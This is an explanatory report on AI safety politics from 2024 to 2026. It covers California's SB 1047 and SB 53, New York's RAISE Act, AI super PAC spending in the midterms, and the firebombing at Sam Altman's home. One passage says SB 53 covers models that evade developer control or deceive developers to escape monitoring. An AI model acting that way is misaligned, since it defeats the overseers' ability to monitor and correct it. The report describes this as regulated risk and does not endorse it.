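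Wiener removed the perjury clause and the division on 15 August. Kohler and Klaus called the clause "arguably extraneous" and thought it had helped make the bill a target for criticism. The advocates turned out not to need the clause, and including it had given their opponents a frightening talking point.

Critics also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, because he owned shares in an AI company while lobbying for a law on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, he responded by giving away about $20 million of equity. This was evidence that he didn't support the bill to get rich, since someone with that motive would have been far less willing to give up the shares. But it didn't address doubts about his competence, and it gave critics who thought he was ideologically committed to regulation no reason to change their minds. Alexander wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being incorruptible,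 but gave no example of an opponent the gesture had won over.

The same standard was awkward for the bill's opponents. Members of Congress cited criticism of the bill by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, who had founded a billion-dollar start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. According to reporting that Alexander quoted, neither her published attack on the bill nor the politicians' statements that relied on it mentioned this.

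Critics charged that the bill rested on science fiction, or "alarmist fantasies" in Kohler and Klaus's summary. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that people did not have to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support the bill, because hackers using AI to bring down critical infrastructure would be bad enough. Other supporters were less restrained. Ari Kagan, co-founder of an AI tools company, told lawmakers that the bill was needed to prevent a disaster like Chernobyl.

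Calvin's answer was accurate about the bill's text, whose opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI later blamed the bill's defeat on this kind of softened warning. At least some legislative staff had seen warnings about extinction, however. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis for a hearing that June, opens by quoting current and former AI company employees on risks up to and including human extinction.

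### Open-source developers and academics

Li's main claim was that the shutdown requirement would devastate the open-source community, meaning people who build on models that anyone may download. That claim was wrong about the final text, which defines a full shutdown as covering only training and models the developer still controls, so it excluded copies on other people's computers.

Open-source developers still had grounds for concern. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified copies of a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that published their models would have had to meet the same standard as those that kept theirs on their own servers, but with fewer tools, because they could not monitor how people used the models. Supporters believed that the amendments had largely solved this problem, and Kohler and Klaus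 thought the first version had used unfamiliar language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models. An objection based only on the February text would have been reasonable but outdated once the bill was amended.

Academics publicly disagreed about the bill. Two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI endorsed it, and Li opposed it. Li's opposition mattered outside universities because politicians cited it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the bill "ill-informed" and cited Li as California's leading AI academic, as reported in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024). Few legislators can judge a technical dispute themselves, so one respected scientist can affect a whole campaign's credibility. Nobody appears to have surveyed academics or open-source developers about whether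 the fight changed their trust in AI safety advocates, so claims that it alienated them rest on what the most vocal people wrote online.

### What the polls measured

Both sides used polls to show that the public agreed with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several. In July 2024 it gave California voters arguments for and against the bill, including the charge that supporters were fearmongering (AIPI, 2024). Another poll, reported in *Poll*, asked about the bill as it stood before Wiener adopted changes that Anthropic wanted. After critics complained about its questions, AIPI wrote another poll with Ball, described in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*.

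The California Chamber of Commerce got the opposite result in its *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo* (2024). It asked voters about a law that would make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not "implement orders from state bureaucrats". The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few small start-ups spend that much. The American Prospect quoted a Democratic strategist who called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition. One of the bill's sponsors paid for a national YouGov poll, reported in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

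| Poll (all 2024) | Who was behind it | Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, July | AIPI | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| California, before the August amendments | AIPI | The bill as then written | 65% | 25% |
| California, joint poll | AIPI and Ball | Agreed with a critic of the bill | 62% | 25% |
| California, August | California Chamber of Commerce | Fines on small start-ups, companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
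| United States, September | Economic Security Project Action | Whether Newsom should sign | 80% | Not given in the announcement |

The joint poll deserves the most weight, because a critic helped word it and support was still more than two to one. The gap between 28% and 80% shows that most people had thought little about the bill before somebody described it to them. Even the joint poll measures approval of a policy, not trust in the people promoting it. An earlier California poll cited by Economic Security Project Action found 77% in favour, and more than two-thirds of voters did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety. People can want a law because they distrust companies, without having heard of the advocates who wrote it.

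A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that significant majorities of Californians supported policies such as whistleblower protection. Their most common worries were about privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. These findings give no sign that the fight over SB 1047 turned the public against regulating AI or made catastrophe a leading concern.

### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would help the state develop workable safeguards. Supporters of SB 1047 were scornful, and Alexander compared the exercise to O.J. Simpson's promise to look for the real killer. The group, led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published its final report in June 2025. It called for transparency about companies' safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but did not endorse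 any bill. According to a supporters' letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the report described "unclear but growing evidence" for risks including AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control.

This was more useful to the advocates than another warning of their own. Li had opposed SB 1047 and had a financial stake in the industry, so nobody could easily dismiss her group's findings as the product of a safety campaign.

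Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept SB 1047's computing threshold but dropped most of the provisions that accompanied it.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
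| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but developers must describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
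| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers on critical risk | New protections only for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Checks on data-centre customers | Required | Not required |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 1047 centered on a standard that the state could enforce against a careless company, whereas under SB 53 a large developer mostly writes its own standard and can be fined for failing to follow it. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California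 Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and the state's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

Newsom spent most of his 2024 veto message objecting that SB 1047 selected models by their computing power and left out small specialised ones. SB 53, which he signed, does both. That objection therefore cannot have been decisive, unless the experts changed his mind. His signature is better explained by SB 53's lighter duties and by a report he had commissioned himself.

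Critics mocked SB 1047 in 2024 for its science-fiction scenarios, but SB 53, which became law a year later, describes such scenarios more openly. Its findings name "loss of control" as a possible catastrophic risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Companies must also report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

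### Rival readings of the fight

Ball feared that the defeat would push advocates into an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He had already seen signs of this when Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Ball thought AI safety could become one more left-wing cause and lose the general enthusiasm for science and technology that had set it apart. He advised advocates to split the bill into smaller pieces and try for audits, transparency or whistleblower protection.

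Some supporters used the same forecast as a threat, warning that SB 1047 was the best deal the industry would ever get and that angrier people would write the next bill. Alexander was more hopeful about the new allies. Socialist magazines had regarded talk of AI doom as advertising for technology companies, but they covered the bill sympathetically. Alexander thought advocates had gained credibility on the left by opposing some of the richest companies in the world.

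The alliance did form, with California's labour federation, the state branch of the service workers' union SEIU and an ironworkers' council all backing SB 53, alongside privacy groups, the University of California and many AI safety organisations. But the bill contained nothing about actors' likenesses, deepfakes or lost jobs. It was narrower than SB 1047 and close to what Ball had recommended, not the harsher bill that had been threatened. Unions may have wanted a win against technology companies, or a share of credit with Wiener, more than particular clauses. Their support is evidence of a working coalition, but much weaker evidence that they had come to believe in catastrophic risk.

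It is unclear whether the fight over SB 1047 hardened the opposition. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, but it was also lobbying on other AI bills. The official analysis of SB 53 lists eight business associations as opponents and no individual AI company. That looks like a softening, although companies often let trade groups oppose a bill for them, and SB 53 contained less to oppose. The industry's later super PAC spending over New York's RAISE Act is a clearer case of escalation.

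The legislature's votes changed less than either reading implies. SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the transparency rules. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, nearly the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. In the Assembly, 59 members voted for SB 53, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), compared with 48 for SB 1047 the year before. A much weaker bill should have attracted more votes even if legislators trusted its backers no more than before, so the Assembly's 11 extra votes are poor evidence that the backers gained credibility. The nearly unchanged Senate vote could even mean they lost a little, unless senators were simply voting by party.

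### How much the first bill explains

SB 1047 led directly to SB 53. Newsom set up an expert group as part of his veto, and Wiener took SB 53's main provisions from the group's report. Without SB 1047, California would probably not have had SB 53 in 2025. Two of SB 1047's three original sponsors returned for the new bill. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had employed Calvin and was the sponsor closest to Hendrycks. It is unknown whether anyone made that change for the sake of appearances.

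Other changes by 2025 would have helped a transparency bill whether or not an earlier bill had failed. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the findings in SB 53, so a duty to publish one required little more of them. AI had also become more capable, and Congress had still not passed an AI safety law.

It is harder to say how the advocates would have fared if Wiener had introduced something like SB 53 in February 2024. Newsom might have signed it, since companies had already made similar promises to the White House. In that case, the fight over SB 1047 needlessly delayed a law by a year and made the advocates some enemies. But Newsom would have had no report from his own experts to rely on, and the industry would have had no stricter bill to compare it with. Eight business associations opposed SB 53 even after seeing SB 1047.

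## New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 elections

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill's co-author, Assembly member Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and the argument over AI regulation became a contest between two groups of very rich donors. Until then, the AI safety movement had relied mostly on persuasion. In 2026 its allies lost the race that mattered most to both sides, despite outspending the industry's allies.

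The original bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train the largest models. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

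Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators restored only part of what she had cut, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is still stricter than California's law in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the largest must disclose their main owners and pay for a new state office to oversee them.

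### Attempts to override the states

Companies facing one state law after another had a simpler option in preemption, where Congress overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Senators could also object to the moratorium for reasons other than fear of an AI catastrophe, such as children's safety or states' rights.

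The push to preempt state AI laws resumed within months. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). His 2026 policy framework again called for preemption, including of state laws on "AI development" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so both sides needed support in Congress.

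### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. An ordinary PAC can give to candidates but faces tight limits. The ordinary PAC that Anthropic set up in April 2026 can take at most $5,000 a year from each employee (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

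Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. The network wanted light regulation under a single set of national rules. In October, Bores and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, announced their campaigns for the House of Representatives in the same week. A month later, Leading the Future pledged to stop Bores.

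The group called this payback for the RAISE Act and promised to oppose like-minded candidates across the country, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. The legislature had already passed the bill by then, and Leading the Future later accepted the weaker version, but the group could still influence the next legislator's decision. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the message as a warning that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

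Public First, a rival network that Anthropic helped fund, had formed to counter that message. Its Democratic arm put its first $450,000 into the race in February 2026, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)).

### The June primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11% (City & State (2026)). The margin was about 5,000 votes.

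Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Totals vary with the groups included. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used Federal Election Commission records to count $21.3 million from the two main networks alone. Much of the difference came from other supporters, including the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, who pledged $3.5 million. On these figures, Bores's outside supporters spent roughly $400 per vote he received.

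Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

### Three explanations, and what November added

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost. If the attack worked as a deterrent, later candidates should have avoided AI regulation or softened their positions. If it mainly made Bores famous, as his allies believe, other targets should have gained from similar attacks. If local politics decided the primary, AI money should have made little difference elsewhere, with most results following party and incumbency.

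The local explanation fits the Manhattan race well. Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, had endorsed Lasher in February, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher. Rogelberg reported that observers had expected Lasher to win. Both leading candidates supported the RAISE Act, so voters who cared about AI safety had no strong reason to choose Bores.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, argued that the attack had helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But the attack also prompted $19 million of friendly advertising, and nobody can tell from one race which of the hostile ads, the news coverage or the friendly ads raised his vote. A candidate without wealthy supporters to pay for such ads might have lost by more.

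The November midterms offered a broader test. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals for the whole election cycle, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

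Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates held safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto super PACs use the same method of backing likely winners. The largest won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The evidence weighed against the deterrence explanation. Wiener won, and so did Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law and made it central to his campaign. Several states had passed new transparency laws by July. Leading the Future did not repeat its campaign against Bores on anything like the same scale, and Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had also lost donors because of the primary. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift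 after OpenAI staff protested, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Still, the threat had not deterred these winners, and election results would not show whether a state legislator had quietly decided against introducing a bill. Rutinel and Wiener also never faced an $8 million attack, and only about $1 million of AI super PAC money had gone into Rutinel's primary by late June. A better test would be to count the AI safety bills introduced in each state before and after the attack on Bores, and to ask legislators who declined to sponsor one why.

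Supporters of the backlash explanation can point to South Carolina. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tally of the closest races in which most Republicans lost, regardless of which AI network had supported them. If voters had been punishing anti-regulation money specifically, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future.

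Party and local circumstances explain most of the election results, but they explain less well how politicians behaved. Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, publicly backed state AI regulation even though he had received more than $2 million of support from Leading the Future. He may have judged that siding with voters on AI would help him more than another $2 million would.

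### Data centres are a different issue

The clearest AI-related votes were on data centres. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* counted 45 local and state questions with complete results, and in 44 of them voters backed restrictions or rejected new developments. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval, so the 44 results are far from being independent votes on one proposal.

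None of them measured belief in catastrophic risk. Campaigners talked mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and the environment, and a resident can vote against a data centre while thinking fears of human extinction are absurd. Blocking a data centre in Ohio may also just move it to another state. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more cited corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. Even the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from a mandate, thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional races.

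AI safety advocates may have gained influence from this without gaining credibility. A new member of Congress who won on electricity prices may vote for a safety bill to oppose the AI companies they blame for those prices. That vote counts as much as one from a member who is worried about AI safety, but it may be less dependable if the bill does nothing about electricity prices.

### Anthropic's money

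Public First's help gave Bores's opponents an argument they would not otherwise have had. He had begun as a legislator under attack from billionaires, but by the spring he had billionaire backers too. Schlossberg told him at a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Leading the Future said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded had set out to buy him a seat. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company.

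Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, and another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's two gifts therefore made up at most about 40% of the nonprofit's total after the July gift.

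Brad Carson, the former congressman who co-leads Public First, denied that the group was Anthropic's tool. He told the Associated Press (in Newsday, 2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, and that the fight was between "two philosophical movements". Larsen, an Anthropic investor, said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Anthropic (2026) argued that the policies it supported would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In July it added that neither of its gifts could be used to influence a candidate's election.

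That restriction is a weak defence, because money for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Carson's answer is stronger. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, although Anthropic had given nothing since February, so evidently many other people cared about the cause. But such nonprofits don't have to name their donors, so a suspicious voter can't easily check who those people were.

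The argument that Anthropic's policy positions serve its own interests is right about some of them and not others. Transparency rules and independent testing would cost it money, and they exempt small developers, so they would do little to keep start-ups out of the market. But Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on AI chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. It may sincerely believe that these controls make the world safer, but a company that cared only about profit would also ask for them.

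Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere about AI risk or to merely want an advantage over its rivals. A sincere company would fund candidates who favour regulation 90% of the time, and a self-interested one 80%. Seeing the donation would then raise the voter's belief that the company is sincere from 50% to 53%. If the company instead accepted a rule that delays its own best product, which a sincere company would do 60% of the time and a self-interested one 15%, that belief would rise from 50% to 80%. Even a large donation is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company with enough at stake would make it too.

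The damage is probably smallest for politicians with a record on AI. Wiener introduced SB 1047 two years before Public First spent anything on him, so nobody can plausibly say that he holds his views because of the money. A newcomer without such a record would find the charge much harder to answer. So would researchers at organisations that never took Anthropic's money, if legislators cannot tell those organisations from the ones that did.

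Public First's spending in Manhattan is also hard to justify by its effect on the seat. Carson had said before the primary that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would win either way. If so, the roughly $15 million that Public First spent mainly served to promise other legislators help if the industry attacked them. The spending made that promise believable, but it also meant opposing a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act who was almost certain to go to Congress if he won the primary.

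## The attack on Sam Altman's home, April 2026

About ten weeks before the Manhattan primary, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The man police arrested had written about human extinction and had posted on a chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. Within two days, a White House adviser blamed "doomers" in general. The FTX and OpenAI crises had involved people with standing in the AI safety movement or in effective altruism. The movement had to answer for this suspect even though he had no such standing.

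### The allegations and the court case

In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos alleged that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

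In the first part of the document, "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill, and he listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. If the suspect wrote the document, he himself gave fear of extinction as a motive.

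Federal prosecutors charged the suspect with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and arson of the gate, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026).

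Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. A judge denied him bail later that month, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. At a hearing on 8 July, the court scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The bail ruling did not decide his guilt, and as of July no court had convicted him.

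The defense and prosecution disagree about the defendant's state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. She also told the Associated Press (2026) that he had been advocating "peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw someone diligently pursuing what he believed was his mission (Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). By July the court had heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of ordinary prosecution), but his lawyers were not seeking it for the time being.

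It is also unclear whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking in June for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but people who called him a lone attacker in April could not have known whether he acted alone.

### Thirty-four messages

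PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the group's account of its link to the suspect. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

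Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that one message, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Many peaceful campaigners write similar sentences, so the message would have been a poor predictor of an attack.

He was more explicit in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, where he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). He also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a separate protest group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him yes, and he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum but, if the charges are true, did not change his plans.

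Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, expelled them for wanting to break the law in protests. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

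Elmore's decision to expel the two men is better evidence of her standards than a statement issued after an attack, because she made it before there was a scandal to distance herself from. But the expulsion gave PauseAI only limited protection. The men founded another group with a similar name, and in April *Fortune* published an article to help readers tell the groups apart. Elmore could not expel them from the movement, which is the problem Tirole described.

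### Blame for the "doomers"

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and technology investor, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". In another post he called the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title he misquoted. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes the first post and Jenkins's call for the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Krishnan's posts came months before the wider White House campaign against effective altruism.

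Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in effect that doomers had a very dark view of humanity and that putting such ideas out has consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers. He softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, which acknowledged that people had legitimate reasons to question AI.

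Most people who assigned blame for the attack chose someone they had already been arguing with. Altman first suspected journalism. According to *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026), he wrote a blog post in which he called *The New Yorker*'s investigation of him "incendiary" and wondered about the power of words. Other people pointed out that AI executives, including Altman, had themselves warned of mass destruction.

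The safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said the same day that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate (Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026)). The institute was more exposed than most groups because its 2023 pause letter had inspired PauseAI's name and it is now PauseAI's largest single funder. A hostile reader could therefore link the suspect to the institute through PauseAI, although neither connection involves anyone encouraging violence.

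An audience learns little from condemnations of this kind, since a group that secretly approved would issue one too. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the safety community. But he conceded that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and said that preventing radicalisation had to be a continuing effort.

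Some of the public reacted differently. In *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, Roytburg (2026) found that comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly approved of the attack, and some demanded the suspect's release. People who comment on such posts are not a representative sample of the public, and some were probably joking. Roytburg also cited a Gallup poll in which about a third of Generation Z said AI made them angry and nearly half said it made them afraid, but people can be angry at a technology without wanting its makers dead.

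The sociologist Alex Hanna told Roytburg that most people angry at AI were ordinary consumers, and that it was a mistake to lump them together with people who fear extinction. If so, the loudest approval of the attack came from people whom AI safety groups had never reached and could not easily restrain.

### Does a warning of extinction invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, argued that young and anxious followers who keep hearing that extinction is imminent can be radicalised without anyone telling them to attack. She did not accuse Elmore or Yudkowsky of advocating violence. She read Moreno-Gama's Discord posts as evidence of a long process of this kind, and she thought the lockdown at OpenAI in November had been a warning.

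The charge has some logic, because someone who believes that a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone may think that killing one of them is the lesser evil. That reasoning fails even if the belief is true, since OpenAI's staff and its competitors would carry on without Altman, and an attack makes it harder to pass regulation that might restrain them. But a person in a mental health crisis may not consider these objections.

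Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* replied with the example of climate activism. Campaigners have told people for decades that climate change threatens their existence, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, while warnings about superintelligence often concern a handful of companies and the next few years.

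The rarity of violence also doesn't establish whether the warnings contributed to it. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten million people come to believe there is a serious risk of extinction, and that this belief leads one of them to commit an attack they would not otherwise have committed. Critics would be right that the message led to an attack, but defenders would also be right that the other 9,999,999 people remained peaceful and that it would be absurd to judge them by the exception.

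Some risk of violence and threats would remain even without extinction warnings, because other anger at AI has also led to violence. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and Gibson found a note reading "No data centers". Police had not announced a motive. Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

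Wright distinguished causing something from being morally responsible for it. He argued that speakers are not to blame for violence they neither advocate nor intend, but that it is still fair to ask whether their words make it more likely, so that careful people can choose better ones. He saw no more reason to attribute the attack to Yudkowsky's arguments than to the impression that rich men were blocking regulation. His example was Greg Brockman, whose donations to Leading the Future could persuade a frightened person that ordinary politics was closed to them.

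PauseAI similarly argued that without peaceful organisations like itself, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave this some support by pointing to the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody heeded their complaints about machinery. But Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful organisation for two years and apparently used it only as a place to post, so we can learn little from his case about people who join campaigns. Testing the claim would require comparing those people with equally worried people who never joined, and there have been far too few attacks for that.

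### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety had already had to decide how much inflammatory language to tolerate. It hired John Sherman, a podcast host and former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said a "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to walk to the labs and "burn them down". The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down once it understood the risk.

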